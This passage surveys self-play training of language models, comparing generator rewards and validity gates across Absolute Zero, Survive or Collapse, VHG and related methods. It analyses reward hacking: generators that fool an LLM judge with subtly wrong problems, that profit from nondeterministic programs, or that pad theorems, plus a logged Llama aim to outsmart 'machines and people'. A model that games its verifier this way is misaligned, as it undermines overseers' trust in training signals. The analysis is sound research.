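### Zero reward or a penalty

Search Self-Play gives a rejected question a reward of 0. Lu and colleagues also tried −0.1, and training collapsed. The share of valid questions fell towards zero and the generator's output became increasingly random. The learner's reward kept rising, but this was misleading because the learner was practising only on a fixed store of old questions.

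This small change had a large effect because the generator trains with REINFORCE, which takes one sample for each starting answer and multiplies the update by the reward. If failed questions get a reward of 0, they produce no update, and the generator learns only from questions that pass. A reward of −0.1 makes the rejected text less probable without making any better text more probable. Most questions fail early in training, so nearly every update at that stage is a penalty. Lu and colleagues describe a spiral in which the penalty makes the output more random, and random output is more often invalid.

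*WIST* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same penalty of −0.1 for question-and-answer pairs that fail a rule-based validator. Its generator reads a web page and writes eight pairs, and the learner attempts the questions without the page. A group-based update like GRPO's compares pairs from the same page, so it favours valid pairs over rejected ones, and WIST skips a page that yields no valid pair. This probably makes the penalty safer than in Search Self-Play, though the paper has no run without the penalty.

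For a pair that passes the validator, the generator's reward is

r = exp(−(s(1 − s) − 0.25)² / 0.02)

which is 1 at s = 0.5. A pair that passes the rules but has a wrong reference answer earns about 0.04 if no attempt matches it and 0.82 if two of eight do. WIST has no open-book test to catch such a pair. It still raised the average benchmark score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 33.3 to 43.1, compared with 40.6 for R-Zero.

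Zhu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Tempo-Zero*, can check more because they don't rely on the generator for the answer. A program produces a short video and records every event in it, and this record supplies the correct answer. The generator chooses an event and writes a multiple-choice question about it. Its reward is

r = g × (average of a difficulty score and a novelty score)

where g is 1 if the question passes a set of checks and 0 if it fails any of them. The checks cover the format, whether the question suits the task, and whether it gives away the answer. Exactly one option must match the recorded answer, and the wrong options must be clearly different from it and from each other.

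Before the generator writes a question, Tempo-Zero also checks that the frames shown to the learner contain the answer. The learner sees only some frames of the video, so an event could begin or end between two of them. The program recalculates each answer from the visible frames and discards it if the result is missing or different. The generator still chooses the wording, so a question can be ambiguous even when its options are correct.

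## Self-play on Python programs, with and without a check on the programs

Reliable answers come more directly from computer programs than from Tempo-Zero's videos, because running a program answers the question about it. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used this in *Absolute Zero* to train a language model without any outside problems. The model writes short Python programs and answers questions about them, and a code executor runs the programs to get the correct answers. The only example the researchers provided was a program that returns its input unchanged.

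### Three questions about a program

Each task in Absolute Zero consists of a program, an input and the output that the program gives for that input. The generator and the learner are the same model with different prompts, and the learner has to work out the missing part:

- In deduction, it sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and finds an input. Any input that produces the output counts as correct.
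- In induction, it sees some inputs with their outputs, along with a short message about the program, and writes a program that fits. The executor then tests this program on inputs that the learner has not seen.

Suppose a program subtracts the smallest number in a list from the largest. In a deduction task, the learner is given the input [4, 9, 1] and should answer 8. In an abduction task, it is given the output 8 and could answer [4, 9, 1] or [0, 8].

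For deduction and abduction, the generator writes a program and an input but not the output. The executor runs the program and records the output. This prevents wrong answer keys like those in Humanity's Last Exam, as long as the program has only one possible output for that input.

The learner makes eight attempts at each task, and the generator earns

r = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and 0 if s = 0 or s = 1

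This reward is the same as the stumping reward, except that it is zero for a task the learner never solves. It is 0.875 for a task the learner solves once in eight attempts and 0.5 for one it solves four times in eight, so it favours the harder task, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

### The checks on programs

A program must pass three checks before the learner sees it:

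1. It runs on the given input without an error and returns something.
2. It uses none of the forbidden Python modules, which include those for random numbers, dates and times.
3. It gives the same output when the executor runs it twice.

These checks act as a validity gate on both the training data and the reward. Zhao and colleagues count a program that fails the checks as a formatting error, which gets a reward of −1. In Search Self-Play, a penalty of only −0.1 made training collapse. Absolute Zero's penalty is probably safer because each update first subtracts the average reward for the same role and type of task. Early in training, when many programs fail, a valid program is therefore above average even if its reward is 0.

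The third check would probably let through a program that joins a set of words into a sentence, even though the program's output can differ between runs. Python keeps the items of a set in an order that depends on their hashes, which are numbers it computes from the items. For text, Python normally changes these hashes every time it starts. The published code for the check calls the program's function twice within one script, where the hashes stay the same.

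The checks also set no requirements for the message in an induction task, although infinitely many programs can fit a handful of examples. In one published task, the hidden program looks up a fixed value for each number from 0 to 4 and adds up the values. The message contains only a request for the rule and a statement that the function turns a list of integers into one integer. The learner could solve this task because the five examples it was shown are enough to work out all five values once it guesses that the program adds them. The task would also have passed the checks if none of those examples had contained a 4, even though the learner would then have had no way to work out the value for 4.

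### What Absolute Zero achieved

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on three coding benchmarks and six maths benchmarks, none of which used the training tasks. The overall score is the mean of the coding average and the maths average.

| Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 40.1 | 53.3 |
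| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 |

The 7B coding model improved most in maths, from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on programs. Its overall score was 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on human-curated problems. That margin is small given that each model answered each question once and two of the maths tests have only 30 questions. One more correct answer on either of those tests would raise the overall score by about 0.3 points. Most of the comparison models had trained on either maths or code, not both. A Llama model trained on 8,500 maths problems scored 20.5, higher than the Llama model trained with Absolute Zero.

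Training the generator accounted for a small part of the gain. When Zhao and colleagues trained the 7B base model only as a learner, it still scored 45.4, a gain of 5.6 points compared with 7 under full training. Other changes lowered the score more. It fell to 43.8 when the generator's prompt no longer included past programs, and to 43.3 when the model practised only deduction.

Some programs passed every check but were still poor exercises. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues asked the generator to build new programs out of its earlier ones, hoping that the tasks would become steadily harder. The generator often wrote a new program that only returned the old program's result. Other programs contained variables that gave away the answer. Removing these variables lowered the model's scores on the self-play tasks, so Zhao and colleagues left them in.

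The generator also tended to make code more convoluted than it needed to be. In a training run with Llama, it wrote in its reasoning that it aimed to design an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted Python function" that would outsmart machines and people. Zhao and colleagues flag this passage as a safety concern. The prompt had asked for programs whose behaviour is hard to deduce, so the passage may only restate the instructions in more colourful language.

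### Changing the generator's reward

Chae, Alam and Rastogi, in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, tested whether Absolute Zero would work better with a reward that peaks at a solve rate of one half, as R-Zero's does at 50 per cent agreement. Their reward is

r = 1 − 2|s − 0.5| if 0 < s < 1, and 0 otherwise

| Correct attempts | Stumping reward | Absolute Zero | Chae and colleagues |
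|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two rewards rank a task solved once and a task solved four times in opposite orders. Yet with the new reward, the 7B coding model's final validation accuracy was only 2 per cent lower. Its entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, hardly changed. Chae and colleagues conclude that reward shaping alone is not enough and that R-Zero's gains probably came from other parts of its method.

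A difference of 2 per cent on one model could easily be chance, so this result is only weak evidence that Absolute Zero's reward is better. It is stronger evidence that the shape of the reward matters little, at least when the executor and the checks stay in place. Both rewards are zero for a task that the learner never solves, so the comparison doesn't test the plain stumping reward.

Chae and colleagues also collected 800 deduction tasks from different stages of training and found that the later ones were harder. R-Zero's developers had reported a similar result, but their low scores could also have come from wrong pseudo-labels or ambiguous questions. Chae and colleagues got their answers from an executor, which makes it more likely that their tasks really did become harder.

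### Seven runs with and without a gate

*Survive or Collapse* tests what happens without the checks. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base as both generator and learner, using GRPO for up to 700 steps. They kept only the deduction task, in which the learner predicts a program's output. Their gate admits a program to the training pool if it runs without error and gives the same output twice. With the gate off, anything from the generator that can be parsed as a task enters the pool.

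Both versions of the generator's reward are the plain stumping reward, 1 − s, with s estimated from eight attempts. They differ only in the reference answer:

- With the executor as reference, s is the share of attempts that match the program's real output.
- With the generator's own claim as reference, s is the share that match the output the generator says the program will give.

Suppose the program adds 2 and 2 and the learner always answers 4. The generator earns 0 if the executor supplies the reference answer. If the generator supplies the reference answer instead and gives 5, it earns 1.

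The learner also has two possible rewards. The correctness reward is 1 if an attempt matches the executor's output and 0 otherwise. The agreement reward is the fraction of the group of 16 attempts that gave the same answer. If 12 attempts give the answer 7, each of them receives 0.75, whether or not 7 is right.

The table gives accuracy at predicting outputs, measured on separate test programs. The last column gives the results on a simpler control language.

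| Gate | Generator's reference | Learner's reward | Python | Control language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | Executor | Correctness | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Executor | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Own claim | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Executor | Correctness | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Own claim | Correctness | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Executor | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
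| Off | Own claim | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On Python, every run with the check finished between 0.67 and 0.71, and every run without it finished at 0.007 or below. The choice of reward made almost no difference by comparison. Runs with the check also improved on tests of predicting inputs and writing code, while runs without it collapsed on both.

These differences are far too large to be sampling error. The rise from 0.14 is harder to interpret, because the researchers had no baseline that rewarded only the answer's format. Some of the gain may come from learning the required format, as it did in Self-Questioning Language Models.

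### Two routes to collapse

When the learner's reward depends on correctness, the programs cause the problem. Without a gate, the generator in *Survive or Collapse* produced programs whose output depended on hash order (as when joining a set of words), on how Python displays decimals, or on side effects. A program with a side effect might, for example, add a line to a file and return the number of lines, which increases with each run. The learner may trace such a program perfectly and still not match the recorded output, and the generator earns the stumping reward for this failure.

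Python displays 0.1 + 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004, so a learner that answers 0.3 gets no reward. A gate that compares two runs would still admit this program, because Python shows the same digits every time. The gate also removes programs that crash. The experiments switched the two checks off together, so their results can't separate the damage caused by crashes from the damage caused by changing outputs.

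An uninformative reward also doesn't fully explain why accuracy fell from 0.14 to almost zero. If the learner fails every attempt at a program, that program produces no update, so accuracy should stay roughly the same. One possible cause is that the generator and the learner share weights, so training the generator to write faulty programs may also have damaged the model's ability to answer questions.

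The agreement reward leads to collapse in another way. A group earns the full reward if all 16 attempts give the same answer, even a wrong one. The advantages are then zero, so training does not correct the mistake. The researchers tracked this by subtracting the learner's accuracy from its agreement reward. Without the gate, the difference reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps, which means that the learner's attempts agreed almost completely and were almost always wrong.

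The control language separates the two routes. Its expressions use 15 operators and two integer variables. For example, MAX(x, NEG(y)) gives 5 when x is 2 and y is −5. Every valid expression outputs exactly one integer, so sets, decimals and side effects can't cause ambiguity. The language was also new to the model.

Without the gate, the runs with a correctness reward finished at 0.50 and 0.58, close to the starting accuracy of 0.53. With an agreement reward, accuracy still fell, to 0.38 and 0.18. Removing ambiguity from the language therefore prevented the collapse under the correctness reward but not the one under the agreement reward. With 150 test expressions, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way. The fall to 0.18 is well outside that margin, but the gated runs' improvement to about 0.6 is close to its edge.

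With the gate on, the agreement reward succeeded even though a learner could still earn full reward by answering 0 to every valid program. A likely reason that training avoided this solution is that attempts which trace a valid program correctly all reach the same answer, while mistakes tend to differ, so agreement usually favours the right answer when there is one. This might not hold for programs that are hard enough for the learner to make the same mistake repeatedly, which is the limit that He and colleagues describe for rewards based on a model's own answers.

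### A gate that leaks

Real checks make mistakes, so the researchers also tried a gate that admits each failed program with a fixed probability, which they varied from 0 to 100 per cent between runs. In these runs, the generator used its own claim as the reference and the learner received the agreement reward.

At a 5 per cent leak, accuracy on output prediction was 0.668, almost the same as the 0.674 with the strict gate. But the difference between agreement and accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44. The learner was becoming much more consistent than correct before its test score fell noticeably.

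Accuracy was still 0.651 at a 20 per cent leak but fell to 0.004 at 40 per cent. A mixed score, which averages this test with easier and less closely related ones, was 0.329 at the 40 per cent leak, slightly above its starting value of 0.313. It fell below its starting value only at 70 per cent, where it went from 0.316 to 0.305. *Survive or Collapse* describes this as a hidden failure, because the mixed score still looked good after the model had lost the skill it was practising. The mixed score was 0.619 with the strict gate, so nearly all of its gain had disappeared at the 40 per cent leak. A developer who compared the score only with that of the untrained model would have missed this loss.

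The leak rate is not the share of faulty programs in the training pool, which also depends on how often the generator's programs fail:

| Programs that fail the check | Faulty share of admitted programs, 5% leak | Faulty share of admitted programs, 40% leak |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 29% |
| 90% | 31% | 78% |

The same gate therefore gives much less protection if the generator starts to write more faulty programs, which the stumping reward encourages. This feedback may be why self-play tolerates fewer errors than training on fixed tasks. *Survive or Collapse* cites research by Plesner and others in which learners trained on a fixed set of tasks still reached most of their usual performance when up to 15 per cent of the marks were wrong.

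To test whether faulty programs did harm only at the start, the researchers also trained with a strict gate for 150 steps and then allowed a 5 per cent leak. Accuracy kept up with the strict run until step 400, but it was 0.420 compared with 0.674 at step 450, and 0.481 compared with 0.686 at step 500. This doesn't fit well with the earlier run that had a 5 per cent leak from the start, which finished at 0.668. Variation between runs may explain the discrepancy, since it seems unlikely that 150 steps of cleaner data made the model more fragile. The paper reports no repeated runs that would test this.

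### A generator with access to the truth

Among the ungated Python runs with an agreement reward, the run that used the executor's answers as reference collapsed faster than the one that used the generator's own claims, although both ended near zero. This is the opposite of what one would expect, and the researchers call it the Grounded Proposer Paradox.

They attribute this result to the programs each generator writes. With access to the truth, the generator concentrates on clean, well-structured programs, and the learner can quickly settle on a shared answer for each. This access doesn't make the learner more accurate, because the learner's own reward doesn't use the truth. Clean programs are not harmful in themselves, since the same pair of rewards reached 0.67 with the gate on.

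This explanation is uncertain. Elsewhere, *Survive or Collapse* attributes the collapse to ambiguous programs, on which it says agreement is easiest to maximise. If so, cleaner programs should slow the collapse. Alternatively, a generator scored against the outputs it claims can earn the full reward by misstating the output of an easy program, so it is under less pressure to change its programs. A generator scored by the executor has to write programs that the learner really fails, which can include faulty ones.

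The final scores on the control language also point the other way. The run with the executor as reference ended at 0.38, and the run with the generator's own claim as reference ended at 0.18. These scores don't measure how fast the runs changed, but they give no sign that access to the truth made matters worse. For now, the paradox is best treated as an observation about one pair of runs.

### Whether a reward could replace the gate

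*Survive or Collapse* concludes that a strict gate is enough for stability and that none of the rewards it tested is enough without one. Training with a strict gate was stable for three combinations on each of two tasks. But a gate is not enough with every reward, since Search Self-Play kept invalid questions out of its training data and still collapsed when rejected questions were penalized.

The second half depends heavily on which rewards the researchers tried. Both generator rewards were 1 − s, and neither penalised an invalid program or gave zero for an unsolved one. Absolute Zero's reward does both. All the runs used a single 4B model. The experiments therefore show that the stumping reward is unsafe without a gate, whichever of the two references it uses, but not whether a better generator reward could keep an ungated run stable.

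To penalise invalid programs, the reward would need the same information as the gate, which is whether the program ran and gave the same output twice. Lai and colleagues put such a check inside the reward for generated integrals. A penalty alone may not be enough, because the learner would still train on faulty programs until the generator stopped writing them, while a gate keeps them out from the first step. Once an executor has checked a program, there is little reason not to use the result in both the reward and the gate, as Zhao and colleagues did.

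The gate also did not make the generator productive. Late in training with the strict gate, only about 0.7 per cent of the generator's 128 outputs per step entered the pool, or roughly one new program per step. In the run with the executor as reference and a correctness reward, the learner improved quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly as it practised on stored programs, and stopped improving after about step 440.

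The researchers attribute the low rate to a rule that matches tasks to the learner's ability. They do not attribute it to the validity gate, because admitting more faulty programs did not raise the rate until training had collapsed. They do not describe the rule in detail. If it rejects tasks that are too hard, the stumping reward favors tasks that the rule rejects. The gate would then keep faulty programs from the learner, but the generator would still be rewarded for programs that nobody could use.

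The researchers suggest addressing the shortage of new tasks with a better curriculum or occasional tasks from outside, and advise against loosening the gate. *CompassPlay*, which uses Absolute Zero as a comparison, instead changes the generator's reward, basing it on how much the learner improves.

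## Checking the answer before rewarding difficulty: generated integrals and the VHG method

*Survive or Collapse* used its check to keep faulty programs out of the training data, but the generator's reward ignored the result. Lai and colleagues use the check in both places. In their method, VHG (short for verifier-backed hard problem generation), the generator writes a problem together with its answer and earns

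r = 1 − s if a verifier accepts the pair, and 0 otherwise

An accepted problem that the learner never solves therefore receives the full reward of 1, whereas Absolute Zero gives such a task no reward. Rewarding unsolved problems is safe only if the verifier is reliable, so Lai and colleagues began with a kind of problem that software can check almost perfectly.

### Why integrals suit the method

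Integrating a function f means finding a function F whose derivative is f. Differentiation follows fixed rules, but integration often depends on spotting a trick. A generator can therefore start from F, differentiate it, and present the result as a problem that is much harder to solve than it was to write. The verifier uses SymPy, a Python library for algebra, to differentiate the proposed answer F and check that the result equals f.

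In one of the paper's examples, the generator starts from −1/x. Multiplying this by sin(ln|x|) gives

F = −sin(ln|x|) / x

The derivative of −1/x is 1/x², and the derivative of sin(ln|x|) is cos(ln|x|)/x. By the product rule,

F′ = sin(ln|x|)/x² − cos(ln|x|)/x² = (sin(ln|x|) − cos(ln|x|)) / x²

The learner receives only the last expression and has to recover F. If the generator had written a plus sign between the two terms, F′ would not match the problem, and the pair would earn 0 even if the learner failed every attempt.

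The verifier accepted 4,076 pairs while Lai and colleagues were building their training set, and only two of them failed a later check. But the verifier checks only whether the answer is correct, not whether the problem is worth solving. The paper prints two integrals that the 4B learner never solved. Each integrand is the derivative of the seed function times a logarithm or a cube root, written as a long, unsimplified sum. Part of the difficulty is probably keeping track of the terms.

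### Valid problems first, then harder ones

The generator and the learner both start from Qwen3-4B-Base. Lai and colleagues first fine-tuned the generator on a few hundred examples written by a stronger model, then trained it with GRPO for 200 steps. The last column below shows an estimate of the average reward, calculated by multiplying the share of valid pairs by 1 minus their solve rate.

| Step | Valid pairs | Solve rate on valid pairs | Average reward |
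|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.6% | 36.2% | 0.20 |
| 50 | 65.2% | 42.0% | 0.38 |
| 200 | 75.5% | 17.6% | 0.62 |

At the start, more than two-thirds of the pairs earned no reward because their answers were wrong, so the generator could increase its reward most by producing correct answers. The valid problems became slightly easier during the first 50 steps. After that, most of the gain came from harder problems. Between steps 50 and 200, the share of outputs that were both valid and hard (a solve rate of at most 30 per cent) rose from 27.5 to 58.5 per cent.

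The measurements use 330 outputs, ten for each of 33 seed functions. At step 200, 249 of them were valid, but many were repeats, and only 102 different integrals appeared among them. The reward has no term for variety, and the varied seeds only partly make up for this.

### Results for the learner

Lai and colleagues then trained the learner on 3,939 generated integrals mixed with problems they had collected from other sources. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts. The competition and qualifier problems come from a benchmark based on the MIT Integration Bee, and the stress test consists of integrals from textbooks and websites.

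| Training | Competition (66 problems) | Qualifier (177) | Stress test (532) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 | 52.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO on existing problems | 38.8 | 66.5 | 60.3 |
| The same, plus the generator's warm-up examples | 43.0 | 66.4 | 57.5 |
| R-Zero, best of three iterations | 31.9 | 62.8 | 52.9 |
| VHG | 45.4 | 69.4 | 64.7 |

A revised version of the paper, with three rounds of generator training, gives 51.0 per cent on the competition problems.

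In the table, VHG beats the best alternative on the competition set by 2.4 points, which is fewer than two problems out of 66. The stress test is more convincing because it is eight times as large and VHG leads by 4.4 points. VHG's lead over R-Zero is much wider, but the verifier can't account for all of it, since VHG also had warm-up examples and a supply of existing problems. Lai and colleagues say they compared the two as complete systems and could not match their configurations.

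### The problems that a majority vote loses

Suppose R-Zero's learner solves a valid integral once in ten attempts and makes the same sign error in four others. The majority vote then selects the wrong answer as the reference. The problem passes R-Zero's filter with 40 per cent agreement, and training reinforces the error. In VHG, the reference answer is the F that SymPy has checked, so the solve rate is 0.1 and the generator's reward is 0.9.

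If none of the ten attempts is right, no vote among them can produce the right answer. A pseudo-label also needs at least one attempt to support it, so the measured solve rate can't be below 0.1. Lai and colleagues found no R-Zero problems with a solve rate below 0.1, while 46.0 per cent of VHG's candidates were in that range. Validity still fell as difficulty rose, but SymPy could pick out the valid problems. Lai and colleagues attribute the fall to the greater chance of a mistake in writing a complicated problem.

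The learner never solved 1,144 of the 4,076 accepted integrals, so VHG gives its highest reward to problems the learner can't yet learn from. These problems may still be useful to a stronger model. On a set of 1,000 such integrals, Qwen3-32B succeeded in 47 per cent of its attempts and solved an estimated 86 per cent of the problems at least once in eight tries.

### General mathematics with a model as judge

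Most areas of mathematics have no operation like differentiation that turns an answer back into its question. For general maths problems, Lai and colleagues used a less reliable verifier with two stages. Fixed rules first reject malformed outputs, near-copies of the seed problem, and solutions with no final answer or more than one. A language model, GPT-5.4, then reads the seed and the new problem, each with its solution. It decides whether:

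- the problem is well-posed;
- the solution is correct;
- the problem is recognisably related to the seed;
- the problem is more than a trivial rewording;
- the final answer covers everything the question asks for.

The verifier accepts a pair only if all five verdicts are positive. The judge also has instructions to reject any problem whose intended answer is "no solution" or "impossible". This rule excludes some legitimate questions, but it is meant to stop the generator from using such problems as an easy way to make learners fail.

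With VHG, the learner's overall score across eight benchmarks rose from 56.8 to 69.0 per cent. In the appendix's comparisons, however, ordinary GRPO on existing problems reached 67.6, or 67.5 with the warm-up examples added, so the generated problems account for only about 1.4 of the 12.2 points gained. R-Zero reached 66.2 at best. VHG scored higher than ordinary GRPO on MATH (79.0 compared with 76.8) but slightly lower on AIME 2024. Lai and colleagues do not claim that the differences are statistically significant.

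The judge accepted 44.9 per cent of the 46,080 pairs it read for the learner's training data. Lai and colleagues give no error rate for these decisions, and they acknowledge that the judge can accept subtle errors and underspecified problems. Some indirect evidence comes from 100 accepted problems that the 4B learner never solved. Qwen3-32B matched the reference answer at least once in eight tries on about 71 per cent of them, so most of those answers are probably right. The other 29 per cent could be very hard problems or have wrong reference answers.

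One of the paper's challenge problems shows why a judge needs to check that a problem's conditions are consistent. The problem gives the values of two products of tangents of half-angles in a triangle ABC, along with the condition that the sides satisfy a/13 = b/15. The task is to find tan((A − B)/2) × tan(C/2). By the law of tangents, this equals (a − b)/(a + b), which is −2/28, or −1/14. The two products are not needed for this calculation, but they already fix the shape of the triangle, including the ratio of a to b, so the condition on the sides is either redundant or contradictory. If it is contradictory, no such triangle exists, although a solver who uses only that condition will still get −1/14. A judge who checks only that the solution leads to its stated answer would miss the contradiction.

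### What the generator gains by fooling the judge

If the learner solves a sound problem in three attempts out of four, the generator earns a reward of 0.25. If the generator instead writes a problem with a subtly wrong answer that no attempt matches, it earns 1 whenever the judge accepts the pair. The faulty problem therefore earns more on average if the judge misses that kind of mistake more than a quarter of the time. A judge with a low overall error rate could still miss one kind of mistake this often, and training would then make that mistake more common.

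The generator has less incentive to write faulty problems as it gets better at writing hard, valid ones. If the learner solves a valid problem only once in eight attempts, a faulty problem would bring a higher average reward only if the judge missed the mistake more than 87.5 per cent of the time.

For general maths, Lai and colleagues also restrict the learner's main training data to problems with a solve rate between 0.1 and 0.9. This filter removes a faulty problem if no attempt matches its wrong answer, but the generator keeps the reward for producing it.

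Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Evolve*, give their judge's opinion of the question a much weaker role. One model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, writes the questions, answers them and judges both. Its reward as generator is

r = (quality + difficulty + format) / 3

Quality is the judge's score for the question, and difficulty is 1 minus the judge's average score for the answers. Because the reward averages quality, difficulty and a format score, high difficulty can make up for low quality. Suppose an unsolvable question gets 0.2 for quality, its answers average 0.1, and its format is correct. Its reward is (0.2 + 0.9 + 1)/3, or 0.70. A clear question in the correct format, with a quality of 0.9 and answers that average 0.9, gets only 0.67. Under VHG's rule, with the same scores and a judge that rejects the unsolvable question, the unsolvable question would get 0 and the clear one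 0.1.

Multi-Agent Evolve keeps questions with a quality score below 0.7 out of the learner's data. But its scoring guide gives ambiguous questions between 4 and 7 out of 10, so one that scores 7 would just pass. The judge has no reference answers, and it is rewarded only for writing its score in the required format. All three roles share the same weights, so training the other two also changes the judge, but nothing in the judge's reward makes its scores accurate. The model still improved by an average of 4.54 per cent across several benchmarks.

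### Exact checks on programs

Some programming tasks can be checked as strictly as integrals. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses Verus, a tool that proves that Rust programs meet a formal specification. The generator writes only the specification, which defines the allowed inputs and what must be true of the output. The learner writes the program and any proof steps that Verus needs, so the generator never supplies an answer that could be wrong. If Verus accepts a program, the program meets its specification for every allowed input, whereas ordinary tests can show this only for the inputs they try.

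Verus can reject a correct program when it cannot complete the proof. A method like GRPO would have penalised some correct programs for this, so Wilf and colleagues fine-tuned the learner only on accepted ones. They also did not train the generator with a reward, but showed it earlier specifications labelled by difficulty and asked for a new one at a chosen level. This controlled difficulty only loosely, with an average solve rate of 0.55 for specifications meant to be easy and 0.36 for those meant to be hard.

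On Dafny2Verus, a benchmark whose specifications also served as the starting problems, the learner solved 65.6 per cent of tasks on a single attempt. It solved 34.5 per cent when trained without newly generated specifications, and 31.8 per cent when trained on every generated solution, whether or not Verus accepted it.

Acceptance does not show that the specification is correct. Suppose it requires a sorting program to return a sorted list but doesn't require the list to contain the original items. A program that always returns an empty list would pass. A stricter proof checker would not help, because the program meets the specification as written.

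### When valid outputs are too rare to learn from

*ANCORA* (Yang, 2026) trained the generator as well, using the same 3B coding model and Verus. The untrained model solved only 0.4 per cent of Dafny2Verus tasks, and when reinforcement learning started from that point, training collapsed and the generator produced fewer and fewer valid specifications. If each attempt has a 0.4 per cent chance of success, all eight attempts in a group fail about 97 per cent of the time, and the group produces no update. In the rare group with one success, the update depends heavily on that single example, which makes its direction noisy. Yang suggests that the optimiser then keeps moving the model in that direction during later groups that provide no signal.

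Changing the difficulty reward did not prevent this. According to Yang, the generator can collapse under a reward that peaks at a solve rate of one half, one that favours very low solve rates, or one that is given only for a single success. Yang fixed the problem by making valid outputs more common before reinforcement learning began. The model was fine-tuned on 68 basic examples with reasoning from larger models, then on its own outputs that Verus had accepted. This raised the success rate to 26.6 per cent. At that rate, only about 8 per cent of groups of eight would contain no successes if all tasks were equally hard.

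In the main run, the generator received a reward of 1 if exactly one of the learner's eight attempts succeeded and 0 otherwise. An impossible specification therefore earns nothing. A trivial one also earns little if the learner finds the shortcut, because most attempts then succeed. Rough rules also reject specifications with empty requirements, though they can miss some. Yang tried giving partial credit for features such as required clauses, but this repeatedly made the final results worse. Yang now uses the checks only to decide whether an output is eligible, and calls this principle "gate, do not grade".

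After reinforcement learning, the model solved 81.5 per cent of Dafny2Verus tasks, or 74.3 per cent with the prompt format that Wilf and colleagues used. Propose, Solve, Verify reports 65.6 per cent. Part of this lead may come from the warm-up examples, so it doesn't show how much the generator's reward contributed. Yang also reports only one full training run.

### A cap for answers that disagree

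Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, apply a similar idea to planning problems, such as deciding what a factory should make to earn the most profit. The generator writes a description in words, a formal mathematical model of the problem, and code to solve it. Separate optimisation software solves the formal model, and the result becomes the reference answer. The generator earns

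r = validity × consistency × structure

Validity is 1 if the software finds an optimal solution and 0 otherwise, so an invalid model earns nothing. Consistency is 1 if the generator's code gives the same optimum. If it doesn't, a fixed value below 1 caps the reward, but a valid model with faulty code still earns something. The structure score is higher when constraints interact, and Jiang and colleagues adjust its target to resemble problems of medium difficulty for the current learner.

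Neither check compares the formal model with the description, which is all the learner sees. Suppose the description allows 30 hours of labour, but the model and the code both allow 40. The software solves the model, the code gives the same answer, and the pair gets full marks for validity and consistency. A learner that reads the description correctly will usually get a different answer and be marked wrong.

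But the generator gains little by exploiting this, because its reward does not rise when the learner fails. The system also discards problems that the learner never solves, which would remove most such mismatches. A small mismatch could survive, since the grader accepts any answer within 1 per cent of the reference.

### Filtering the data or changing the reward

A filter on the training data protects the learner from invalid pairs, while a gate in the reward changes what the generator learns to write. When VHG's integral training began, an average valid pair earned about 0.64. Most invalid pairs would earn more than that under the plain stumping reward. A filter would keep them from the learner, but the generator would still be rewarded for writing them, so the supply of valid pairs would shrink. With the gate, invalid pairs earn 0 and training favours valid ones.

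To measure this effect, researchers would need to train two generators with the same data filter and include the check in only one generator's reward. None of these experiments does this. VHG's comparison with R-Zero changes the source of the answers, the reward and the training data at once. *Survive or Collapse* shows that a data filter alone can keep a learner stable, but it has no matching run with the check in the generator's reward.

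Two other experiments come closer, because they keep the filters but don't train the generator. In Yang's run without generator updates, the learner kept pace with the full method at first, but levelled off by step 300 and was 14.4 points behind at step 499. In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, the average score across six benchmarks was 81.6 per cent with generator training and 75.1 per cent without it. Both results suggest that training the generator helps beyond filtering alone, but neither experiment compares a gated reward with an ungated one.

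Part of these gains may come from practice at writing problems, as in Search Self-Play, because the generator and learner share weights in both systems. Jiang and colleagues' generator has to write formal models and code, as the learner does, and a version trained only as a generator still averaged 69.1 per cent. A test of the gate could avoid this complication by using Lai and colleagues' separate generator, and could use SymPy to count the valid problems each version produced.

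## Valid but useless theorems: long self-play runs in Lean

SymPy could check the answer to one of VHG's integrals, but not whether the integral was worth solving. Bailey and colleagues found that a generator can exploit this gap in formal theorem proving. They rewarded the generator for theorems that the learner could prove only rarely. Late in training, most of its theorems had long conclusions that joined several statements with "or". The learner's proofs were correct, but the extra practice did not help it prove more of the theorems the researchers cared about.

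Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. Its compiler accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms, the theorem's premises and earlier results. The generator therefore writes only a statement, without a reference answer that could be wrong. A false statement has no proof, so its solve rate is always 0.

### STP and its safeguards

Dong and Ma (2025), in *STP*, had already trained a generator and a learner together in Lean. STP stands for Self-play Theorem Prover. Its generator receives a theorem that the learner has proved, the proof, and a lemma (a supporting result) from that proof, and then writes a new theorem. The learner makes 32 attempts at it. Dong and Ma then fine-tune the generator on new theorems that meet three conditions:

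- The learner proves the theorem at least once, but in no more than a quarter of its attempts.
- A correct proof uses the lemma from the prompt.
- The theorem is not among the fifth with the shortest proofs relative to the length of the statement.

The last condition is meant to remove theorems that are artificially hard because their conclusions are complicated. It uses the ratio of proof length to statement length. A 300-character statement with a 60-character proof has a ratio of 0.2, and reversing the lengths gives 5. But the filter always removes one-fifth of the theorems, so if half of them were needlessly complicated, most of those would stay. A complicated statement with an equally complicated proof would also pass.

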